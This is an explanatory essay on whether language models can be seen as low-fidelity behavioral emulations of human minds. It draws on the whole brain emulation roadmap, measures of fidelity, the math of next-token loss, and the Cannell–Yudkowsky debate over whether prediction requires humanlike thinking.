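# Language models as low-fidelity behavioral emulations of human minds

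## What is an emulation of a mind, and what would a low-fidelity one be?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means running a model of one particular brain on a computer, in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. In fiction this is usually called uploading, and the economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting mind an "em". Some writers long expected WBE to produce human-level artificial intelligence before anyone designed it from scratch, and hoped that a mind copied from a person would keep a person's motives.

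Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain. Developers make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, without scanning any brains. They train an artificial neural network to predict text, most of it written by people. Some writers argue that training on this text copies human thinking at the level of output instead of neurons. On that view, a language model is a crude emulation of human minds in general. How much sense this claim makes depends on what "emulation" and "crude" mean. The people who planned brain emulation defined "emulation" fairly exactly.

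### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the three-stage plan that later work on the subject starts from. The plan grew out of a workshop the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in 2007.

The first step is scanning, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Software then traces each cell in the images, identifies its type and connections, estimates how strongly each synapse transmits, and stores the results in a database. Finally, a computer uses this data to run a model of the brain, applying to each part the rules for how it changes from moment to moment. A simulated or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

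Whole brain emulation requires no theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules governing them could be enough, even if nobody understands how they produce thought. The developers of language models did not need a theory of thinking either.

The plan does require "scale separation", a level of detail below which the finer workings stop mattering to the behavior of the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels, from modules that handle high-level information down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the necessary detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that if only the brain's wiring diagram matters, copying it is a very hard but feasible engineering job, but if neurochemistry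 matters too, it is much less clear how to proceed. He also doubts that the same answer applies to everything mental. Anything that plays the role of a belief may be a belief, whatever it is made of, but it is less obvious that the experience of seeing green works that way.

Progress has been confined to small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. For humans, it reports about one cubic millimeter of mapped cortex, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons.

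### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the other machine's processor and memory. It copies the stored bits and the operations on them, but not the electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

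A footnote makes this precise. Describe a system by its state $x(t)$, a rule $f$ that turns the present state and the input $I$ into the next state, and a function $g$ that reads an output off the state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its rule is also the same as the first system's ($F = f$), allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of states. This excludes a system whose outputs match only because of how $G$ produces them. For example, a table of stored products and a program that multiplies digit by digit and carries give the same answers within the table's range, but only the program emulates a schoolchild multiplying on paper.

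(Taken literally the definition is too strict for brains. Their dynamics are probably chaotic, so even an excellent copy would drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the copy's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise.)

By this definition, a system that only matches outputs is a simulation, however good the match. Zanichelli and colleagues apply this distinction to a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model might reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They attribute this to the diary containing far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain.

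Sandberg and Bostrom had made a similar argument with numbers. A brain has at least $10^{14}$ synaptic strengths, scattered over $10^{22}$ possible connections, while a recording of a person's experiences and actions over a lifetime comes to less than $2 \times 10^{14}$ bits. If the wiring had no regularities, just listing which connections exist would take about 28 bits per synapse, or more than ten times the size of the recording. The wiring surely does have regularities, so the true gap is smaller by some unknown amount. The argument is also about copying one individual's brain. It leaves open whether a network could learn something that people have in common from records of very many of them, which is closer to what happens with language models.

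A "behavioral emulation" is a system trained to reproduce what people say and do, with no constraint on how it does so. This use of "emulation" is looser than in the 2008 vocabulary, where such a system is a simulation until someone shows that its internal workings match as well.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom also drew up a ladder of success criteria, here in paraphrase:

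| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects in the brain at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with one software object for each brain object |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Running the model yields a good range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
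| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behavior and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation, or person emulation | The emulation can fill a particular social role, and people accept it there; doing every task of a normally human job is the example |
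| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The result really is a continuation of the original mind, either the same person or a surviving successor |

They regard levels 1a, 1b and 2 as milestones, not yet as emulations. They mostly leave aside the three criteria at level 6, which they call poorly understood and hard to operationalize.

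A language model meets none of the ladder's criteria below level 6a. It has no parts list, scan or database of any brain, and it does not go through slow-wave sleep. It also lacks the full human range of behavior and learning, because it has no body and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. But level 6a requires only that the emulation can do the work of a role and that people accept it in that role. A language model that did everything a translator does, for clients who were content to treat it as their translator, would fit that description. The limiting case of 6a, in which people who know the original person cannot tell whose responses they are getting, also depends only on responses.

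Sandberg and Bostrom could fairly object that 6a describes what "the emulation" can do, so it doesn't apply to something that isn't an emulation. The ladder grades emulations and doesn't test whether something is one. Sandberg and Bostrom do expect success at lower levels to lead to success at higher ones, since a sufficiently fine-grained functional emulation would also meet some or all of the other criteria. But nothing in the table implies that success at a higher level brings success at the lower ones. Filling a human role is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about what is going on inside.

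Language models look like poor emulations of the brain's internal workings. Zanichelli and colleagues rate candidate emulations on separate scales for outputs and for internals, which include wiring, cell types, plasticity and timing. Ordinary artificial neural networks rank near the bottom of the internal scales. Their wiring isn't copied from a brain, they have a single type of unit, and they have no real counterpart to the timing of nerve signals.

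Writers on brain emulation already had the idea of low fidelity. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions copies that are humanlike without being any specific human, and copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects. Bostrom had flawed brain scans in mind, but either description could also fit a language model, and much of the disagreement about these systems is about which one fits better.

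### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program looks up the token that in fact came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that this token would have received a little more probability. In symbols, training reduces the sum of

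$$-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

over the whole body of text. Only the probabilities affect the score. How the network arrives at them does not enter into it, which is why "no constraint on how" belongs in the definition of behavioral emulation.

Predicting text well can still be demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. A network needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue it correctly. The paper's other example is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model tested on this story had David write a lukewarm reference. The paper takes this to involve modeling what both characters believe and want, though how far prediction requires such modeling is a separate question.

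A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It generates text by picking a token according to its probabilities, appending it, and repeating. It continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. One early way to get useful answers was to show the model sample conversations with a helpful assistant and let it write the assistant's next line.

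Developers then change the weights again in what they call post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists several varieties. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from conversations that people have selected, which is still imitation, but of more carefully chosen examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rates them, often using a second network trained on human preferences. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not a person would ever have written them. RL therefore complicates the view that language models are copies of people.

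Marks and colleagues favor an account in which pretraining gives the network many personas, meaning characters with fairly stable traits, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They grant that the networks differ greatly from brains and that the training is quite unlike human learning, but they find the result strikingly humanlike. In the *persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, Anthropic even claims that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not humanlike. This is a developer's impression of its own product, and it does not establish which human features the product has.

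### Four kinds of fidelity

Suppose ten people work in an office, and five of them eat lunch at noon and five at two. Someone writes a program to predict when each will eat.

Suppose five of ten office workers eat lunch at noon and the other five eat at two. A program that predicts one o'clock for everybody gets the average right but is wrong about all ten. A second program might predict two o'clock for the people who eat at noon, and noon for those who eat at two. It gets both the average and the spread right, but is still wrong about everyone by two hours. A third program reads the staff calendar and gets every person right. But nothing in it corresponds to hunger, habit or wanting to eat with a friend, so it can't make a prediction on a day when the calendar is blank.

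"Fidelity" can therefore mean four things: matching people on average, matching the spread among people, matching one particular person, and matching the internal processing that produces the behavior. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) defines the first three, which concern outputs, as item-mean, distributional and individual fidelity. It also uses the swapping trick, showing that shuffling a model's predictions among survey participants preserves the averages and spreads but removes individual fidelity. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation adds the fourth, internal fidelity.

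*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared six ways of simulating office workers' days with records of actual days. On all thirteen of its measures of how activities are distributed, pooling everyone's data made the error look smaller than comparing person with person did. A simulator can produce a realistic average day without reproducing any individual's days. Pooled results can also hide errors about subgroups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) illustrates this with three sets of generated survey answers that all reproduce the overall distribution exactly but do not necessarily represent the groups within it.

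Language models, too, can do well on one kind of fidelity and poorly on another, and improving one can worsen another. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, researchers had given GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a description of each participant drawn from earlier surveys and had it predict that person's answers to new questions. Across 133 questions, its average predictions correlated at 0.77 with the average human answers, but the spread of its predictions was typically only 63 percent of the human spread. The predictions accounted for 4.4 percent of the variance in how individuals departed from the average. Fine-tuning the model on people's earlier answers raised the spread to 93 percent of the human figure but made the model worse at capturing what was stable and particular about how a given person answers a given question.

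Researchers have mostly tested whether language models match people's average responses, which is the easiest kind of fidelity to achieve. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Of these, 35 checked averages and nothing more demanding, and only 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) connects this emphasis with an old division in psychology. Experimenters often treat differences between people as noise around an average, whereas researchers who study personality and ability treat those differences as their subject. A headline such as "AI reproduces human responses" usually means that a model matched the average.

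### A weak thesis and a strong one

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished weak from strong equivalence between systems. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a post in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains how the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used the terms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same program, whether on neurons or other hardware. Strong equivalence is near the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels, among the high-level representations, where few workshop participants expected an emulation to succeed.

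The same distinction separates a weak and a strong form of the claim that language models are low-fidelity emulations of human minds. The weak form is that their outputs match what people say and do, with the match measurable separately for the average response, the spread of responses and individual people. The strong form is that models also copy human ways of thinking, so that between question and answer a model goes through steps that correspond, at the level of concepts and inferences, to the steps a person would take. This correspondence only has to be rough, since nobody expects an exact match ($F = f$).

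The weak form can be true when the strong form is false, as with the stored multiplication table. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. A system that behaves like a person for the same reasons a person does should keep doing so in situations its training data don't cover, while a system that only matches outputs may not. Evidence for the weak form can still be evidence for the strong form. If only a few kinds of mechanism could produce such outputs, matching them narrows down what the mechanism can be, though it is hard to know how many kinds could.

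## Why would training on human text copy human thinking?

A few paragraphs of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023) argue that language models copy human minds. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, wrote the essay to attack the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will, by default, kill everyone.

Cannell argues that training on internet text is training on human thoughts, and so "(partially) distilling human minds". In distillation, engineers train a new neural network on the recorded inputs and outputs of existing networks until it responds as they did. Engineers can do this without seeing the original weights, given a great many examples and some idea of the architecture. Cannell says human brains are networks of this kind, and the internet is a record of their inputs and outputs. He is answering Yudkowsky, who had pictured human minds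 as one tiny region in a vast space of possible minds. A mind drawn at random from that space would almost certainly be nothing like ours, but Cannell replies that building an AI isn't a random draw.

He adds that this view predicted what people later saw in language models, which can write poems and code but struggle to multiply large numbers, and which respond to flattery and priming. Quintin Pope, another critic of Yudkowsky, makes a related argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope expects AI systems to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn mostly from text that people wrote.

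Cannell says that distillation removes one reason to expect misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people would not endorse, but does not strongly imply that AI will be aligned. In a discussion under Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he points out that people all have humanlike minds and are still plainly not aligned with one another by default.

### What distillation copies

In ordinary distillation, engineers train a smaller network, the student, to do the same job as a large network they already have, the teacher. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, the teacher gives every possible answer a probability and the student learns to match all those probabilities. According to AI Engineer's history of the technique, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush adapted it to translation in 2016 by training students on complete sentences that the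 teacher had produced. A chosen answer, a distribution over answers and an internal state each preserve different information, according to the same history, and this distinction matters for Cannell's argument.

Written text shows which words a person chose, but not how likely the other words were or what the writer's brain was doing. *Large language models suggest a path to ems* proposes recording brain activity with implants and training a network to reproduce both the activity and the behavior, so that the student (the network) would have to resemble the teacher (the person) internally. Training on text alone doesn't require this resemblance, so the analogy with distillation depends on how much a student can learn from the chosen words, a question that has an exact answer for outputs.

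### Where the loss is lowest

Take a stretch of text $c$, the context, and let $x$ be a possible next token. Write $p(x \mid c)$ for the probability that human text continues from $c$ with $x$, and $q(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the model gives to $x$. In this notation, the quantity that pretraining reduces, called the loss, is $-\log q(x \mid c)$ for the token $x$ that came next. Averaged over the ways people continue from $c$, this is the cross-entropy:

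$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\log q(x \mid c)$$

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x \mid c)$ inside it splits the loss into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\log p(x \mid c)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$, the entropy, measures how unpredictable people are at this point in the text. No amount of training changes it. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from using $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative. To see why, use the fact that the natural logarithm of any positive number $t$ is at most $t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t = q/p$ gives

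$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p \log \frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum_x (q - p) = 0$$

because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The two sides are equal only if $q = p$ for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the human one.

Suppose people follow "She poured herself a cup of" with "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent. With logarithms to base two, a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, which is exactly the entropy of people's choices. A model that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 1.00 bits, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 1.10 bits, even though the latter is right about which word is likelier. The loss rises whenever the model's probability for "tea" is above or below the rate at which people choose it.

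This is the part of Cannell's argument that holds up best. With enough data, a large enough network and a training procedure that finds the minimum, the student's outputs match the teachers'. Real networks only approach this match. The result also covers only contexts that occur in the training text, so it puts no limit on what $q$ does in other contexts.

### Learning from words instead of probabilities

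The formula contains the human probabilities $p$, but the training program only has access to the words people wrote, such as "tea" on one page and "coffee" on another. The optimum is the same, because if $x$ is a random draw from $p$, the expected value of $-\log q(x \mid c)$ is, by definition, the cross-entropy.

A network computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model gives a token probability $q$, the loss changes with that token's score at the rate $q - 1$ when the token comes next and $q$ when it doesn't. Suppose the model currently gives "tea" a probability of 0.5. On the 70 percent of pages where "tea" comes next, the rate for its score is $-0.5$, and on the other 30 percent it is $+0.5$. The average is $-0.2$, which equals $q - p$ with $p = 0.7$. A student model would get the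 same rate from a teacher that reported a probability of 0.7. The average rate reaches zero only when the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7.

Single words are much noisier, though. After $n$ draws, the typical error in an estimate of a probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Estimating the 0.7 to within about 0.01 takes some 2,100 pages that contain the sentence, whereas a teacher that reports its probabilities gives the figure in one example. Long stretches of text also rarely repeat. Most contexts appear only once in the training text, with a single continuation, so the network can estimate $p$ only by treating different contexts as similar. Which contexts it treats as similar depends partly on the network and partly on the text.

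Language models therefore learn from huge amounts of text. Cannell estimates that people think at about ten tokens a second, or about ten billion tokens over thirty years. By his estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about fifty times that many tokens, and GPT-4 from perhaps a thousand lifetimes' worth.

### Many writers at once

A thousand lifetimes' worth of text comes from a great many people, who don't write alike. The human distribution $p$ is therefore a mixture:

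$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_w P(w \mid c)\; p_w(x \mid c)$$

Here $w$ runs over the writers, $p_w(x \mid c)$ is the probability that writer $w$ would continue $c$ with $x$, and $P(w \mid c)$ is the probability that $w$ wrote $c$.

Two writers are enough to show what follows. A and B produce equal amounts of text, all of it answers to yes-or-no questions. A says "yes" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, whatever they answered before. At the top of a page, with no clue about the writer, the best prediction is

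$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

Neither writer behaves like that. Now the first answer turns out to be "yes". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the writer is A becomes

$$P(A \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

and the best prediction for the next answer becomes $0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.77$. A second "yes" raises the chance of A to 0.95 and the prediction to 0.87. If the first answer had been "no", the chance of A would have dropped to 0.11 and the prediction to 0.28.

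A model of an average person, who says "yes" 55 percent of the time regardless of the first answer, would have an average loss of 0.99 bits on the second answer, against 0.81 for a model that updates on the first. In the pages it generated, two answers of "yes" in a row would appear 30 percent of the time instead of 42.5 percent.

Context thus selects a kind of person. In real text, $w$ covers anything about the writer that affects the words, including their trade, mood, native language and recent reading. If a page opens with a plumber complaining about other plumbers' work, some continuations become more likely and others much less likely. A prompt to a chatbot works the same way. Marks and colleagues describe the result as a stock of personas.

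The mixture also has to include everybody, because a base model can't achieve the lowest loss by copying only sensible or kind people. If some people write a word, $\log(p/q)$ grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero, so the loss is especially high when the model leaves out things people write.

A person who spends years watching plumbers can predict what they will do without becoming any good at plumbing. But a language model's prediction of the next word is also what it writes next. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and attributes most of the competence of current language models to it, while attributing the competence of brains to reinforcement learning. This is why a model trained to match the distribution of human text acts like a writer, although predicting a writer may take abilities the writer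 lacks.

Training on human text distills the writing of a population, and the context narrows down which members of that population the model's text resembles. Cannell calls this distilling human minds, which is a less exact description.

### What the text leaves open

A table with three probabilities of a "yes" (0.55 at the start, 0.77 after a "yes" and 0.28 after a "no") predicts the first two answers exactly as well as a program that keeps track of A and B. A model can therefore make these predictions without anything inside it corresponding to either person. Only the probabilities affect the loss, so no amount of text can distinguish two inner processes that give the same probabilities in every context.

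More text from each writer does remove some other ambiguities. Take a different population, in which about 38 percent of writers always say "yes" and the rest say it 28 percent of the time. Pairs of answers from these writers look just like pairs from A and B. With three answers from each writer, the populations differ, because A and B produce three "yes" answers in a row about 37 percent of the time and the other population does so 39 percent of the time. Longer texts can therefore correct a mistaken idea of who the writers are, but they don't determine the mechanism that produces the answers.

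Which mechanism the network ends up with also depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the kinds of solution that training tends to find first. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. Whether they resemble the brain's biases is a separate question from whether the data are human. In the discussion under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Pope said that training on human data makes the two sets of biases at least somewhat similar. He expected a full review to find evidence on both sides, with a small or moderate advantage for convergence, and thought no extreme position was warranted.

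(The same gap causes trouble for people who dismiss language models as mere predictors of the next word. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that training a system on prediction doesn't mean that its inner workings consist of wondering which word comes next, any more than human thinking consists of wondering how to reproduce.)

When readers asked in what sense internet text amounts to human thoughts, Cannell replied that every word of it passed through someone's mind before it was written. He granted that text is an incomplete encoding of thought but said this hardly matters, because with enough data a network can infer what is missing, much as one can reconstruct an image from a small fraction of its pixels.

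Text can reveal some of the thinking that its writer leaves unstated. A detective novelist knows the murderer from chapter one, and that knowledge affects which details she mentions, so a good predictor could pick up on it. In principle, whatever leaves a trace in the words can be recovered from enough of them. But comparing this to filling in missing pixels makes it look easier than it is, because software learns to do that from millions of complete images, and nobody has a collection of complete thoughts to learn from. And where some part of thinking leaves no trace in text at all, more text won't help. Someone who mentally rotates a sofa to see if it will fit through a door usually writes only "it won't fit". One reader remarked in 2023 that GPT-4 had trouble with this sort of three-dimensional visualizing, which is easy even for small children.

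Cannell also replies that people learn from one another through language and manage well enough despite its gaps. But people's brains are already much alike before they learn language, so they can fill in the gaps by drawing on their own minds. A language model lacks that help unless its inductive biases happen to supply something similar.

### Do shared mistakes show shared thinking?

Cannell cites the human mistakes that language models make as evidence of a deeper resemblance. A commenter on his post objected that a model can copy an error without copying the thinking that produced it. If people on the internet often get a certain sum wrong, the model minimizes its loss by predicting the wrong answer. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* goes further and denies that current language models are distillations of human minds.

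A model's errors are more informative when it had no human errors to copy. Another commenter had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 predict the output of a Python interpreter, a program that runs code as the user types it. The code set one variable to 3 and another to 5, swapped them, and divided the first by the second. The right answer is 5/3, about 1.67. The model repeatedly gave 1.0, although it correctly reported the first variable as 5. After it was also prompted for the second variable and correctly gave 3, it got the division right. To the commenter, the mistake looked like that of a person not paying attention. Imitation does not easily explain it, because real interpreters don't make such mistakes and most interpreter transcripts in the training data were presumably real.

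Another reader wasn't convinced that the mistake was so human, because someone who forgot the swap would have said 0.6. A good predictor might also well expect more wrong answers after seeing one. The objection is fair, and this was only one session with one model. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* recommends comparing specific errors and their patterns, since everything makes errors of some general kind.

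Some of the patterns are not human. Researchers found rare tokens, including the username SolidGoldMagikarp, that caused OpenAI's models to give bizarre replies. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* compared such a model to "a very realistic painted statue" that stops looking human where the paint is scratched. These tokens hardly occurred in the training text, so the mathematical results on distillation don't cover them, but they show that the resemblance to humans can break down where human examples are scarce.

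### A predictor with unlimited computing power

In the discussion under Bensinger's post, Cannell argued that language models and brains learn very similar internal functions because they learn from basically the same data, with similar objectives, using approximations to Bayesian inference.

A commenter objected that the same argument would apply to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer could carry out. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and predicts by a weighted vote. It could learn from the same data as people, with the same objective, and its Bayesian inference would be perfect, yet no one would conclude that it thinks as people do. The commenter wanted someone to check that the internal representations of models and people match, and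 did not think the published studies had shown this.

Cannell answered that a predictor of this kind would effectively recreate human brains. Its programs include simulations of whole universes, some with people in them, and text sampled from those universes is text that simulated people wrote. The commenter agreed but thought this was beside the point, because people don't predict one another by simulating universes, and a system with humans somewhere inside it doesn't necessarily think or plan like a human as a whole. Cannell conceded that his reply had been a bit of a tangent. He also agreed that two agents with exactly the same model of the world could have different goals and end up trying to kill each other.

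The objection succeeds against the argument as Cannell stated it, because the same data, the same objective and good inference don't guarantee the same thinking. It applies less to real networks, which can't simulate universes and have to find methods that need less computation. Using human concepts may well be among the least computationally demanding ways to predict human text, since people organized the text around them. But shallow regularities of wording also take little computation to use, and a network with limited capacity may use many of them.

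Cannell also argues that brains and artificial networks will converge on similar solutions because physics allows only a narrow set of efficient ones. That may be true, but it isn't an argument from distillation, since it would apply equally to a network that had never seen human text. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* reports, from brain recordings, that the match between models and the brain's language network peaks fairly early in training, while the models go on improving. This is some evidence against the idea that better prediction always brings a closer likeness.

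### Aliens raised on Earth

Cannell had called language models "extremely human, not alien at all". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked him to compare them with real aliens from a species clever enough to have built an industrial civilization. In his scenario, the aliens are brought to Earth as children and raised in a strange orphanage, where they watch television, read the internet and play video games. Kokotajlo argued that they would still be closer to us than language models are, because Cannell's points about similar learning algorithms and similar biases would apply to them even more strongly.

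Cannell first said that aliens would obviously be more alien than language models, because training one network on the output of others clones the originals. When Kokotajlo pointed out that the aliens in the comparison were raised in an orphanage, which Cannell had overlooked, he said that such children would be "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", provided that their brains were roughly similar in size to human brains and had evolved in reasonably parallel ways. He regards minds as software made largely of culture, so he was comparing human software on computer chips with human software on alien brains. He said that many details determine which would be stranger.

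Nobody can check the ranking, and "alien" has no agreed scale, but the thought experiment is useful because it gives human data to two different learners. If the data alone determined how a system thinks, the aliens and the language models would think alike. Cannell concedes that the learner matters too when he says the answer depends on the details and adds a proviso about the aliens' brains. His point about culture still carries weight, because much of what an adult knows and says came from other people, and a language model has absorbed a great deal of it. Kokotajlo's aliens would have absorbed it too, but they would also have grown up, gotten tired and had to keep living with people they had upset.

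A weaker version of Cannell's reply to Yudkowsky still holds. Training on human text rules out every system that doesn't write as people do, so it is nothing like a random draw from the space of minds. But the remaining systems may differ greatly in how they work internally. Kokotajlo called the massive training on human data a "ray of hope", but put the burden of proof on anyone who concludes from it that things will probably be fine.

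## Does predicting people require thinking as they do?

Training on human text constrains how a model writes but does not determine how it thinks. The main argument that it will not think like a person comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a short post from the same month as Cannell's essay. Yudkowsky argues that predicting what people write is a different and harder task than being a person, so a system that became good at prediction would probably not work the way a person does.

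The dispute that followed mixes three questions that each need their own evidence: how hard the task is, what solution training produces, and whether the network or the character it plays chooses the actions.

### How hard is it to predict text?

Yudkowsky imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To write a line, someone picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A language model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to know what comes next. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product. On the first prime, a model that can't factor the product has a loss of more than 900 bits, while a model that can has a loss of at most one bit, because it doesn't know which prime the writer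 put first.

The difficulty comes from the order of the text, since a line that read "89, 97, 8633" would take only multiplication to predict. Yudkowsky gives a second example with hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it. Someone who only had to produce realistic pairs of hash and text could choose the text first. A predictor that sees the hash first has to break the code. (The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that this contrast needs an imitator who starts from a blank page. Continuing a given text convincingly is, he thinks, even harder than predicting it.)

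Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A reporter describes what happened yesterday, but a network predicting the article has to guess events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the network has to predict word by word, with a fixed number of computing steps for each word. Yudkowsky points out that predicting someone's mistakes is also different from being prone to them. His most extreme example is a person who, when asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a 20 percent chance would have to be far smarter than the speaker.

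So the task keeps getting harder beyond the level of the people who wrote the text. One commenter doubted that this would help much in practice. The commenter thought a model trained on every human chess game and no computer games would become superb at predicting Magnus Carlsen but would still lose badly to a chess program built to win. Another commenter replied that the order of the text matters too. If the records named the winner before listing the moves, a user could write at the top that White wins and let the model fill in White's moves. A good enough predictor might then play better than anyone in its data.

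People are bad at predicting text. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess each next token in passages from the web, showing them the right token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56 percent of the time, and even a model with only 125 million weights beat every player. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them around five hours, and they still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

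Training rewards accurate probabilities more than correct guesses of the most likely token, so a second game measured probabilities. In it, 54 people saw passages with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the loss people would have if they could assign a probability to every token. It was higher than the small GPT-2's loss. The estimate is rough because players could choose from only eleven probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalizes anyone who is bad at judging probabilities.

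An exact copy of a typical player would have gotten about 29 percent of the tokens right, so a network that gets 56 percent right has a skill that people don't have just by being human. The advantage may have ordinary explanations. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have won partly because they store more general knowledge than people do. Unfamiliarity with tokens may also have hurt the players, since the gap shrank considerably when the analysis kept only tokens that were whole words. Training also gives equal weight to things that nobody cares about. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a reader cares whether the model knows the country, but the loss counts "rainy" just as much.

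The models that won this game were still worse than people at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently requires finding only one reasonable continuation, whereas achieving low loss requires assigning good probabilities to all the plausible ones.

### Does a harder task mean stranger thinking?

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. He concluded that it would be surprising if a system solved the task by thinking as humans do. In a reply under the post, Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting text does not cap a system at human intelligence but rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion.

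Kulveit objects that the human brain's task has no upper limit either. Brains predict sensory input, among other things, and doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, a friend of his worked on the data analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. (*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* matches terms used for language models with terms from predictive theories of the brain, such as "predictive loss" with "prediction error".) If both tasks are unlimited, their difficulty can't explain any difference in how the two systems think.

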